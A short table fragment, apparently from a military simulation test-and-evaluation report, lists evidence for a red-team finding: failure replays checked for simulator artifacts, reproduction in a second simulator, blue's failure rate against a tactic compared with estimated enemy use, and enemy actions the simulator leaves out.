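| A replay of each failure, with the checks for simulator artifacts | Attack also works in a second simulator, and two of three officers could repeat it |
| Blue's failure rate against each tactic, how often the enemy might use it and the source of that estimate | 30% failure, 2% use according to intelligence officers; blue misses its requirement above 14% use |
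| Known enemy actions that the simulator leaves out | Launches from civilian trucks, drones with fibre-optic links |
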